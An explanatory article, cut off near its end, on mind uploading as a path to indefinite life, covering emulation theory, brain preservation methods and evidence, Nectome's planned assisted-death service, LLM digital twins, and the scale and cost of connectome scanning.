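# Mind uploading as a route to indefinite life

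## What is mind uploading, and how is it meant to defeat death?

Mind uploading is the proposal to move or copy a person's mind from a brain to a computer. Technicians would record the brain in enough detail to build a working software model of it, and the running model would remember, reason and respond as the person did. Writers on the subject call this running model an upload, whether or not they think it would be conscious or the same person. No one has uploaded a human or any other mammal, and the only complete synapse-by-synapse brain maps come from very small animals such as worms and flies.

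Supporters present mind uploading as a way to live indefinitely, which they argue medicine alone could not achieve. Even if doctors could halt ageing and cure every disease, people would still die in falls, drownings and car crashes. Xu, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality in the United States, 2024*, put the age-adjusted rate of accidental death at 53.3 per 100,000 people a year. If that rate never changed and nothing else killed anyone, the average life would last 100,000 divided by 53.3 years, or roughly 1,900, and half the population would be dead by about 1,300. Discover's *If You Never Aged, How Long Would You Live?* used the same reasoning with earlier figures and reached an average of 1,743 years. These estimates are rough because the accident rate includes falls among frail old people, so a population that stayed young might live longer, but the rate also excludes murder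 and suicide. Americans aged 15 to 24 died from all causes at a rate of 66.9 per 100,000 in 2024, which would give an average life of about 1,500 years if it stayed constant.

A single accident can kill a person because a person has only one body, but software can be copied. Hans Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), imagined a mind stored on something like magnetic tape. If an accident destroyed the machine running the upload, someone could load the tape into another machine and start a new version of the person, who would lack only the memories formed after the tape was made. He wrote that with enough copies in enough places, permanent death would be "highly unlikely". However, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) showed in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* that keeping a fixed number of copies only delays permanent death if the risk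 to each copy stays constant.

Uploading differs from rejuvenation medicine and cryonics in that it would allow a person to be backed up. Rejuvenation medicine would repair the person's existing body. Cryonics, in its original form, stores the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that later doctors can revive them. Either would leave the person with a single living body that an accident could destroy, but both avoid the most disputed questions about uploading because the person keeps their original brain. Cryonics and uploading can share a first step, since a frozen or chemically fixed brain might serve either purpose. However, uploading doesn't require tissue that can live again, as revival does, but only tissue from which a scanner can still read the relevant structure.

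### What the program would have to contain

A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals through branched fibres and sends its own signals out along another fibre. Neurons signal to each other at junctions called synapses. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, synapse by synapse. One person's connectome would be very large. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, estimates that a human brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths.

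A wiring diagram would also be incomplete, because it leaves open how strongly each synapse acts, which chemicals it uses and what combination of inputs will make a given neuron fire. A model also needs functional rules, which describe how neurons respond to inputs and change over time. The brain learns and remembers by altering its synapses and neurons, a capacity known as plasticity. Without it, an upload with a perfect connectome might recall its past but be unable to form new memories.

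Uploading also depends on functionalism, the view that something is a mind because of what its parts do, whatever they are made of. Gears and transistors can carry out the same addition, and on this view neurons and computer chips could carry out the same thought. Carboncopies, an organisation whose website hosts an update of the 2008 roadmap, says that if consciousness arises from the brain's computational structure and not from its biological medium, then in theory it can run on artificial hardware. Much of the philosophical dispute over uploading is about whether consciousness does arise that way.

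### Simulation and emulation

A computer could imitate a person without copying anything about how the person's brain works, so Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished simulation from emulation. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of detail. A whole brain emulation does this for an entire brain.

They also gave a stricter version. Suppose a system's state x changes by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if, starting from a matching state, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once the two systems' states are paired off. A calculator that looks up sums in a stored table may agree with one that carries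 digits on every sum in the table, but only the one that carries digits could emulate another digit-carrying machine.

Taken literally, the strict definition is too demanding for a brain model. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between the model and the brain can grow until they behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom answered that real brains function despite noise, so a model whose errors are smaller than that noise would be practically indistinguishable from one course the original might have taken. An upload would then have to behave as the person could have, but would not have to make the same choice at the same second.

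In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) kept the distinction between simulation and emulation, and illustrated it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely invent a plausible one, whereas an emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. By this test, the commercial "digital selves" that companies build from journals and messages are simulations, however convincing relatives may find them. Zanichelli and colleagues also specified that a whole-brain model must include at least 90 percent of the neurons in the brain it represents.

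### Scan-and-copy

Most technical work assumes scan-and-copy, which means recording a whole brain, usually destroying it, and building the emulation from the record. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the steps researchers now follow with animals. Scientists first record activity in the living brain, and sometimes switch particular neurons on or off to see what follows. After the animal dies, they fix the brain chemically, remove it and cut it into sections that are often tens of nanometres thick. Electron microscopes image the sections, software traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct the software's mistakes.

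The result is a structural map, which modellers use to build a network of artificial neurons and synapses. They adjust its settings until its activity matches recordings made while the original was alive. Finally, they connect the model to a simulated or robotic body, feed it sights and sounds, and compare its behaviour with the original's. Any mismatch points to something the scan missed or the model left out.

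Sandberg and Bostrom argued that mind uploading requires surprisingly little theory of how the brain produces thought. A builder needs a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours. If all goes well, intelligence emerges when the parts run together. But they acknowledged that a builder must know which data are relevant before collecting them, and must understand normal brain function well enough to recognise a faulty emulation.

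### Gradual replacement

The alternative is gradual replacement, in which artificial parts replace neurons a few at a time while the person stays awake. Moravec's account of it is the field's best-known thought experiment. A robot surgeon opens a conscious patient's skull and rests a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain's surface. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and detect the pulses between neurons. Using these measurements, the surgeon writes a program that models the layer, runs it on a computer beside the table, and adjusts it until its signals match those of the living tissue almost perfectly.

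The patient then gets a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes in the hand replace the layer's natural output with the program's. The patient presses and releases the button repeatedly and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the redundant cells and moves the hand a little deeper to start on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts the hand out, the abandoned body dies, and after a moment of quiet and dark the patient wakes in a new artificial body.

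In an earlier essay, Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), the surgeon works through clumps of about 100 neurons, with tiny relays to switch each clump in and out. Both versions are meant to answer the objection that scan-and-copy kills the patient and starts up a replica, by removing any single moment at which that could have happened. But Moravec assumes that the patient never loses consciousness, which a sceptic would want shown. If the patient's experience were fading while the program kept all outward signals intact, the patient would still press the button and report no difference.

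Moravec, in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, called the procedure a real and highly desirable possibility, not only a thought experiment. Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that it would come before scanning a brain by taking it apart. The equipment would have to scan a living, working brain as it changed and connect to it seamlessly at scales below a thousandth of a millimetre, and such equipment could certainly do the easier job of destructive scanning. Both methods turn the patient into a program. Moravec notes that the program's owner could copy it into several machines, producing two or more "thinking, feeling versions of you".

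### Where the idea came from

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who suggested in 1929 that synthetic parts might replace brain cells one by one without breaking the continuity of consciousness, and that a brain open to such repair would have "a practical eternity of existence". Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956) described citizens whose minds are stored in a computer's memory between manufactured bodies. In 1971 George M. Martin, who studied the biology of ageing, discussed transferring minds to machines as an answer to mortality.

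Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was also interested in uploading because he expected machines to overtake people in every field. He argued that genetically engineered humans would still be made of protein and slow neurons, and that a brain transplanted into a robot body would still have limited intelligence. He proposed uploading as a way for individuals to keep up, with near-immortality as one of the benefits.

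Technical study began at about the same time. Ralph Merkle predicted in a 1989 report that a complete analysis of the cellular connections in a structure as large as the human brain was "only a few decades away". In a 1995 sketch, Eugene Leitl proposed combining uploading with cryonics by freezing the brain, dividing it into blocks less than a millimetre across, then thawing, staining and scanning them one by one. Ray Kurzweil introduced uploading to a much larger audience in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which proposed using microscopic probes inside the brain to monitor its neurons. The 2045 Initiative later set a target date for achieving uploading.

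The 2008 roadmap grew out of a 2007 Oxford workshop that deliberately left aside identity, ethics and theories of mind. The roadmap was presented as a first draft and was meant to list assumptions that experiments could prove wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the aims of brain emulation. Their report also leaves out consciousness and the preservation of personality.

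### The chain of claims

Those omissions are reasonable in an engineering document, but they leave a gap between what brain emulation researchers are trying to build and what a person hoping to escape death would need, as the roadmap's scale of success shows.

| Level | Name | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at a given size, with their properties and interactions |
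| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list joined into one map |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | The model shows basic brain activity, such as sleep or waking states |
| 4 | Species generic emulation | The model behaves and learns as a human being does |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | The model resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills |
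| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The model can fill a human role, at the limit without friends noticing |
| 6b | Mind emulation | The model has conscious experience of the same kind |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The model is the original person, or a continuer in whom that person survives |

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that it is not obvious how far success at levels 4 and 5 would lead to success at the last three, and they examined only levels 1 to 5. The scale does not cover models of only part of the brain. A partial brain emulation, meaning a working model of some of the brain's functions or the knowledge to build one, could be useful for research or industry without saving anyone's life.

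For someone who wants to live indefinitely, the scale is also too short at both ends. The brain has to survive in readable condition until the scan, and the finished upload has to keep running. That makes six claims: preservation, scanning, running, consciousness, identity and lasting operation. All six must hold together. A person who gave each claim an 80 percent chance, supposing that the ones before it held, would have to give the whole chain about 26 percent. (The 80 percent is an illustration. Nobody has measured these probabilities.)

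Preservation comes first because later steps cannot recover lost information. If some of a person's memories lie in molecular details that decay after death or that a fixative washes out, even a flawless scan will miss them. For this reason, the startup Nectome proposed to begin preservation while its customers were still alive. If preservation succeeds, scanning must still extract the information from a whole brain, and the largest piece of human brain anyone has imaged at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre.

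A complete brain scan would not by itself yield a working model. Biologists published the first connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986. Almost forty years later, Zanichelli and colleagues reported models that reproduce specific worm behaviours, but none was a complete emulation. Electron microscopy reveals the wiring but very little of the chemistry that determines how neurons function. Running a brain also requires what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level of detail below which a simpler description can capture any difference the finer workings make. They say whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level.

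Experiments can in principle settle these first three claims. Consciousness is harder to test, because a program that faithfully reproduced a person's behaviour would say it was conscious whether or not it was. Sandberg and Bostrom think that enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence that mental states can exist in different physical materials. That inference relies on functionalism, since the researchers would be observing function. *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011) likewise draws attention to the philosophical assumptions that the roadmap defends because the technology needs them.

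A conscious upload would not have to be the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom remark that even an exact material copy of a brain would meet every criterion on their scale "possibly excepting those for 6c", the level concerned with personal identity. The difficulty is clearest in branching, where two or more successors have equal claims to be the same person. Two uploads from one scan could both be conscious, remember the same childhood, and claim to own the same house. If neither is the original, the person who was scanned has died, and the uploads are different people who are very similar.

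Even if an upload were conscious and the same person as the original, it would still need electricity, repairs, compatible machines and somebody willing to provide them for as long as it lived. Backups help against the loss of a single computer, but not against a common-mode risk, a danger that destroys all copies at once, such as a fault in the software that manages them all.

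## What would have to be saved of a dying person, and can it be saved?

The information for an upload might come from a dying person's brain or from records of their life, such as letters, messages, photographs and recordings. The brain is the better source if anyone can preserve it, because it holds memories the person never wrote down. But it starts to break down as soon as blood stops flowing, and a preservation team may have only minutes to act. Records are easy to store and read, but they contain only what the person expressed.

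What a team has to save from the brain depends on how the brain stores long-term memories. Ongoing electrical activity can't be what stores them, because surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and the patients still wake with their memories. Most neuroscientists look for memories in the brain's structure, meaning the pattern and strength of the synapses that connect neurons. If they are right, preservation succeeds when someone can later recover that structure from the tissue. If some memories depend on finer molecular details, the team has to save those too.

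### How aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation works

Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation combines two older techniques. Neuroscientists could fix a brain almost instantly with aldehydes, a family of chemicals that includes formaldehyde, but had no plan for keeping it intact for a century. Cryonicists could store a brain indefinitely at very low temperatures, but damaged it while preparing it for the cold. Aurelia Song, who later co-founded the startup Nectome, developed the combined method at the company 21st Century Medicine and published it with Gregory Fahy in 2015. She gives her own account of the work in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026).

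The procedure begins with blood washout. A surgeon connects a pump to the arteries and uses it to push a clear solution through the vessels, flushing out blood that would otherwise block them. The pump then sends the aldehyde along the same route. The aldehyde forms chemical bridges, called cross-links, between neighbouring proteins. The cross-links hold the cells and synapses in position and halt decay.

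Next the team adds a cryoprotectant, an antifreeze that replaces much of the water in the tissue so that damaging ice can't form. This is the hardest step, because the blood-brain barrier, the lining of the brain's blood vessels, keeps most of it out. Water leaves the tissue faster than cryoprotectant enters, and the brain shrivels. In an unfixed brain, the shrinkage makes it difficult or impossible to tell whether the connections have survived. Fixed tissue is stable enough for the team to raise the concentration slowly, over hours. Song found that even very long perfusion (pumping fluid through the vessels) did not prevent dehydration by itself, so she also had to find a way to get the cryoprotectant past the barrier.

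The last step is cold storage. Newsweek reported in 2016 that the treatment allowed 21st Century Medicine to cool a rabbit brain to −135 °C. At that temperature the fluid in the tissue sets like glass, without ice crystals, and chemical change almost stops.

The cross-links that protect the brain's structure also rule out ordinary revival, because living cells need proteins that can move and change shape, and fixation locks them together. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, write that current technology cannot undo the cross-links selectively enough. Restoring the original tissue would take molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that could rebuild it molecule by molecule. Anyone who chooses this method is therefore betting on either such machines or uploading.

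Researchers who avoid fixatives can at least test whether tissue works again after storage. *Scientists Successfully Freeze and Rewarm Mouse Brain Slices* covers a 2026 experiment in which German and colleagues cooled tissue from the mouse hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, to a glassy state and recovered some of its function on rewarming. Nobody has revived a whole mammal after such storage, or shown that storage without fixatives preserves the wiring of a whole mammalian brain. According to *Structural brain preservation* (2024), a review of the available methods, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation was the only one that had preserved a mammalian connectome and also had an accepted argument that the result would last at least 100 years. That gives someone hoping to be uploaded a reason to prefer it.

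### What the preservation prize tested

Much of the evidence for the method comes from a competition. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus who maps neural connections, started the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2010. Cryonics organisations were publishing single images of severely dehydrated tissue, and Hayworth could not tell from them whether anyone could trace a neuron through it. He raised $100,000 from a donor and offered it to anyone who could do better. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* lists the main requirement as preserving the connectome of a whole large mammal brain. Entrants also had to show that the brain would very likely last for 100 years. A smaller award covered animals such as rabbits.

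To judge Song's entry, Hayworth spent three days watching her preserve, cool, rewarm and process a rabbit and a pig, and put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he left them. He then cut and imaged the samples himself at Janelia, at 8 and 16 nanometre resolution. A synapse is typically about 100 nanometres wide, so the images were sharp enough to show whether a person could trace fibres to and from it. Hayworth and Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who worked on the fruit fly connectome, traced neurons through the image stacks and agreed that the entry met the standard. 21st Century Medicine won the small mammal award of $26,735 in 2016 and the large mammal prize in 2018.

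The judges could not image a whole brain, so they sampled it. McKenzie and colleagues explain that the rules called for biopsies from any region that looked poorly preserved to the naked eye, and from other regions chosen arbitrarily or at random. This was a sensible way to look for damage, although it could have missed small gaps in preservation elsewhere. The Brain Preservation Foundation was not a disinterested judge, since its *21st Century Medicine’s Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* acknowledges that the foundation helped fund the experiments. It reduced that concern by releasing the images and the original three-dimensional data for anyone to check.

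Even a perfect score would not have shown that the method preserves memories or that it could be used on a dying person. The judges tested whether they could trace connections, and nobody tried to read a memory from the tissue. When the Brain Preservation Foundation announced the pig result, it quoted Hayworth's call for neuroscientists and doctors to begin "an open debate" about whether the method keeps the brain's information. The law also does not allow anyone to treat a dying person the way Song treated the animals, which were alive and unconscious when the surgery began, allowing a smooth switch from the heart to the pump.

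### Starting after the heart stops

A preservation team has to wait until the patient is legally dead, and by then the blood has stopped moving. Vessels become blocked, and fixative may not reach parts of the brain. Song first thought that a team might have two hours. She gave up this estimate after examining tissue from animals and human donors, including a 46-year-old man with the nerve disease ALS who had donated his body to research after an assisted death. She began perfusing his body about 90 minutes after he died. Some regions received no fixative, and in one that did, the electron microscope showed swelling around a capillary and blurred tissue between the cells. Hayworth reviewed the images and did not think anyone could trace the connections. Song nonetheless called it the best-preserved whole human brain she had seen.

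The 2026 report *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a second human case, in which preservation began much later. Pathologists removed a woman's brain 20 hours after her assisted suicide and soaked it in fixative for two weeks instead of pumping the fixative through its vessels. In a small sample from the back of the brain, they could still make out synapses and the tiny packets of chemicals inside them. But the surrounding tissue was full of holes, and seeing a synapse is of little use to an uploader who can't follow the fibres leading to it.

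Nectome published its answer to this problem in March 2026, in a preprint by Song, LaVergne and Wróbel. They adapted the method for use after a physician-assisted death and tested it on pigs, whose hearts, vessels and brains resemble those of humans. The procedure uses a blood thinner and much faster surgery, which took four and a half minutes in one pig. They claim in the abstract, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, to have produced whole brains with traceable connections. They also claim to have established that blood washout has to begin within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, a period called the "perfusability window".

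The estimate of 14 minutes rests on three pigs, which is too few to establish a limit. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* (Kalfus, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that brain preservation succeeded in one pig after 13.8 minutes without blood flow and failed in two others after 18.3 and 22.8 minutes. If all three pigs had the same limit, it could lie anywhere between 13.8 and 18.3 minutes. If pigs vary, one success cannot show how often the procedure would work at 13 minutes, or even at 10.

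The microscopy is more encouraging. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) describes intact membranes, clear synapses and nerve fibres that the team could follow in three dimensions, in samples from brains treated within the window. The team did not trace a whole brain or recover any brain activity or memory. Kalfus and colleagues also mention that a post-mortem pig study, apparently the same one, found poorer preservation in the white matter, especially at the far edges of the territory each artery supplies. White matter consists largely of the long fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. If it is damaged, a scan might capture local circuits well but not show how they were connected to each other.

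Kalfus and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of how well fluid flows through the brain after a period without circulation. Individual experiments usually showed a steep decline. In one study of rabbits, a dark tracer filled the whole brain when the interruption lasted less than 5 minutes, but failed to reach about half of it after 15 minutes. The studies' methods differed so much that the reviewers could not find a consistent time at which a brain becomes impossible to perfuse. They also concluded, with high confidence, that nobody has replicated a protocol that achieves near-complete perfusion in nearly all brains after any stated delay. An uploading service would need that kind of reliability because it could not repeat a failed preservation.

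Some of the same studies suggest that treatment could extend the window. When researchers gave rabbits a concentrated sugar solution before stopping blood flow for 15 minutes, the unfilled area fell from 51 percent to 1.5 percent. Other researchers cooled piglets to 18 °C and found flow in every brain region after an hour without circulation. But these treatments began while the animals were alive, and giving them to a dying patient purely to improve preservation would raise legal and ethical problems that the pig experiments avoid.

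The brain's structure probably survives longer than its blood vessels stay open. McKenzie and colleagues asked people who work in preservation how long a promptly cooled brain would stay intact enough for ideal future technology to trace at least 95 percent of its synapses to their cells. Most thought the chance of this would fall to 50 percent between a few hours and five days after cardiac arrest. These were guesses, but if they are roughly right, the main obstacle in the first hour is getting fixative into tissue that still holds the information.

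### How far the evidence can be trusted

Song and Wróbel both work for Nectome, which sells preservation, and they posted the pig study before any journal had peer-reviewed it. Kalfus and colleagues were still citing the preprint in August 2026. Their own review is peer-reviewed but also not fully independent, because all four authors, including Wróbel and Ward, work for organisations that provide brain preservation. They disclose this, and their conclusions do little to help Nectome. The field is so small that most people who understand the procedure have a stake in it.

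Nectome has tried to answer such doubts with a witnessed test. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants, watched Song preserve a rat after a simulated assisted death and a five-minute delay. Song then cut the brain in two, kept one half at −32 °C and put the other in an oven at 60 °C for 12 hours, which she estimates equals at least a week at room temperature. Critch used a random number generator to choose four slices from each half and had a laboratory at Berkeley prepare and image them. After consulting several neuroscientists, he judged that the connections were traceable and that the two halves were almost equally well preserved. He then recommended a $550,000 investment in the company.

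The random choice of slices and the outside laboratory make this better evidence than the company's own pictures. But the test involved one rat, whose brain is hundreds of times smaller than a human's, and a delay of only five minutes. The oven test supports stability over days or weeks, a tiny part of the storage time Nectome has in mind. Future Timeline reports the team's estimate that important molecules would degrade by as little as 0.1 percent over roughly 6,000 years at about −35 °C, but that figure is a projection from chemical theory.

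### The planned service in Oregon

The short window led Nectome to tie its service to assisted dying. A team that must begin within about a quarter of an hour can't wait for a patient to die at an unpredictable moment, so Song concluded that working through ordinary hospices would fail. Oregon lets doctors prescribe a lethal drug to terminally ill adults who are able to make the decision, including those who travel from elsewhere. The patient has to swallow the drug, and Nectome's staff may begin only after legal death. *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (Hoodline, May 2026) reported that the company expected to invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon within months, and that they would donate their bodies and brains to research.

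Nectome set its initial market price at $250,000 and offered a discount for paying in advance, with some people considering places at about $100,000. It plans to set aside enough money from each sale to cover 100 years of storage. Customers would be paying for an undemonstrated result, since McKenzie and colleagues noted in 2025 that no method had achieved prize-level preservation across an entire human brain. Preserving the first volunteers would also be the first real test of whether the pig results apply to humans.

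The requirement for a planned death excludes many of the people uploading is supposed to help. Someone who dies in a car crash or of a sudden heart attack can't use the service, even though protection against accidents was the reason for wanting backups in the first place. A person with advanced dementia can't use it either, because they can no longer make the decision, and they may already have lost many of the memories worth saving. Someone who does qualify faces a hard choice about when to die, because waiting risks an unplanned death and acting early gives up weeks of life for an uncertain benefit.

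In 2018 *MIT Technology Review* reported that Nectome hoped to connect terminally ill people to a heart-lung machine and embalm their brains while they were still alive. MIT ended its research contract with the company within weeks. The university objected that neuroscientists did not know whether any method could preserve all the kinds of molecules involved in memory and the mind. Nectome now starts after legal death, which resolves the legal problem in its original proposal but not the scientific objection, which is about what fixed tissue contains.

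### Would a well-preserved brain still contain the memories?

Nobody has measured how much of a person's memory survives in a fixed brain, so the best available evidence is expert opinion. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for a 2025 paper in *PLOS One*. About 70 percent agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through patterns of connection and synaptic strengths. But the median respondent gave odds of only about 40 percent that any long-term memories could in principle be extracted from a static snapshot of the brain's structure, and a similar figure for building an emulation from a preserved brain.

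The two answers are compatible. A neuroscientist may believe that synapses store memories and still doubt that a still image reveals the brain's functional rules. A preserved brain might contain those rules in molecules that nobody knows how to interpret. Song argues that fixation retains virtually all of the brain's proteins, genetic material and fats as well as its synapses. If so, the information could be present even if today's microscopes can't detect it. But "virtually all" describes how much material is retained, and no one knows which molecules are essential to preserving a person.

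McKenzie and colleagues put similar questions to people who carry out, study or fund preservation. They invited 46 people and received 22 replies between April and June 2025. They warned that this group is likely to be more optimistic than scientists in general. Of the 21 who gave a standard answer on memory, 17 agreed that it consists primarily of connections and synaptic strengths. The same number said that if connections could be traced in enough samples from a brain, they would be more than 95 percent confident that most long-term memories and the information critical to identity had survived. Four said no indirect measurement of this kind could convince them.

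The practitioners' optimism had limits. The researchers asked them to imagine that they, or someone they knew who had signed up, died within a month. On average, the practitioners gave high estimates of the chance that each of several problems would by itself prevent revival, whether by destroying the necessary information or in some other way.

| Possible cause of failure | Average estimate |
|---|---|
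| Current methods lose too much even when everything goes well | 38% |
| The person dies too far from a provider | 36% |
| The team carries out the procedure badly | 35% |
| Nobody discovers the death soon enough | 34% |
| The organisation storing the brain fails | 33% |
| Humanity dies out during storage | 32% |

These risks overlap, so multiplying them would not give the overall chance of success. On average, people who had spent much of their careers on preservation put the chance that even a flawless procedure would fail at more than one in three. They gave whole brain emulation an average 62 percent chance of ever being technically able to revive people preserved by 2025, against 53 percent for molecular nanotechnology, though they disagreed about whether an emulation would count as revival. With only 22 respondents, small differences between these figures mean little.

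Both surveys measure opinion, and an experiment could provide better evidence. One practitioner wanted evidence that preserving connections goes together with preserving memories in mammals. Researchers could, for example, train each animal on one of two tasks, preserve its brain, and ask colleagues who weren't told the task to identify it from the tissue. A success would show that at least one memory had survived in readable form. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the information might be there even if the colleagues couldn't yet read it.

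### Keeping the records instead

Some supporters propose to avoid the dying brain altogether. A mindfile is a collection of digital records about one person, such as emails, diaries, photographs, videos and answers to personality questionnaires. The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt popularised the term and the hope that future software could recreate the person from such a collection. One practitioner whom McKenzie and colleagues surveyed asked whether a clone raised with detailed records of someone's experiences, hopes and dreams would bring that person back. They answered that biostasis, which means preserving people in the hope of reviving them, aims to recover a person from the physical brain and possibly the body, not from what the person left behind.

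Language models have made a limited version of the mindfile easy to build. A developer starts with a model already trained on an enormous amount of other people's text, then either trains it further on one person's writing or supplies extracts from that writing with each question. The model predicts plausible next words, and with enough examples it can pick up the person's phrases, opinions and sense of humour. Anyone can preserve the files cheaply, without surgery or a deadline, and copy them as often as they like.

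Such a model is still a simulation and not an emulation, as the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* argued using the example of a diary. A diary records only some of a brain's outputs, and many different internal states can produce the same outputs. Two people might write identical entries about a wedding while only one of them remembers an argument in the car park. Even a perfect analysis of the entries could not reveal which of them wrote the diary, because the entries don't record that difference.

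Someone who wrote 1,000 words a day for 60 years would leave about 22 million words, or roughly 130 million characters. The roadmap's figure of 10^14 synaptic strengths works out to about 760,000 synapses for each of those characters. Video files are far larger, but most of their data describes light and sound, not what anyone was thinking.

A copy may not need most of those synapses, because people resemble each other and a language model already contains much general knowledge about how they think and talk. The records might only have to supply what made the person different from others. Researchers can test this while the person is alive by building a "digital twin" and comparing its answers with the real person's.

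Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model to create an agent simulating each person. On a standard social survey, the agents matched people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Agents given only basic facts such as age, sex and politics reached about 70 percent. Much of the apparent likeness therefore came from knowing what kind of person was answering, and the long interview added a smaller improvement.

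Later work with harder comparisons was less favourable. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) built twins from extensive earlier data on members of an American panel, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means the twins captured none of the differences between people and 1 means they captured them perfectly. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's did. Detailed personal data helped the model predict how people would differ from one another, but did little to help it predict a particular person's exact answer.

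These results support the diary argument but don't prove it, because better models and richer records may produce closer twins, and people themselves don't always give the same answer when asked a question twice. But the studies tested opinions and choices, which are probably the easiest part of a person to infer from the outside. A twin that matched every survey answer could still contain nothing about an event that the person remembered but never mentioned.

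Records could still be useful to someone whose brain has been preserved. Letters and videos might serve as a crude substitute for the live recordings that researchers use to adjust animal models. Records could also help test the upload. A person might describe a few private memories in a sealed file kept from the upload's builders. If the upload later recalled those events correctly, that would be evidence that the memories had come from the brain.

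## What would it take to scan a human brain and run it on a computer?

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. An uploading team would have to record how they connect, work out how they respond and change, and build a computer large enough to run the resulting model. Every estimate of what this would take for a whole brain comes from scaling up work on much smaller pieces of tissue, and many could be wrong by a factor of ten.

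### Scanning the tissue

The thinnest nerve fibres determine how fine the scan must be. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, can be as narrow as 50 nanometres and still run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across to follow such fibres and see the synapses between them. At 20 nanometres, one millimetre of axon passes through 50,000 images, and a single tracing mistake can attach the rest of the fibre to the wrong neuron.

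Electron microscopes easily reach this resolution. The fastest split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan neighbouring patches of tissue at once. They can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but sample changes and downtime reduce the long-run rate to between 100 and 200 million.

At the higher of those rates, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, twenty such microscopes would take about four years to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. This is a projection, since nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain synapse by synapse. The arithmetic is sound, because at 10 nanometres the brain contains 5 × 10^17 voxels, which one microscope would take 79 years to record. But they also estimate that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes, or 200 to 250 microscope-years instead of about 80. The lower figure is probably based on almost nothing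 going wrong.

A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres has 2,400 times the volume of that mouse brain. Scaling up the lower mouse figure gives about 190,000 microscope-years, and scaling up the higher one gives 480,000 to 600,000. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite an estimate of 30,000 microscopes working for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years, which falls between the two.

The cost is less certain than the time. Running one of these microscopes costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, so 190,000 microscope-years would cost $1.7 trillion to $8.3 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the State of Brain Emulation Report's short summary of the same project's findings, instead associates a human connectome with a budget of $100 billion, or a little over one dollar for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. That budget depends on the summary's forecast that the price will fall to about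 one dollar per neuron by 2030. Recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron, a price at which a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

### Making the brain bigger instead

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that a cheaper light microscope can resolve the detail. Technicians soak a slice of fixed brain in chemicals that form a gel throughout it, then add water. The gel swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly, separating structures that were too close together for a light microscope to distinguish.

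In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used a version of expansion microscopy called LICONN to enlarge mouse tissue about 16-fold in each direction. They reached an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 nanometres in depth, and traced neurons about as accurately as the best electron microscopy projects. Their standard microscope took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, one microscope would need about 890,000 years to image a human brain, which is longer than the highest estimate for an electron microscope.

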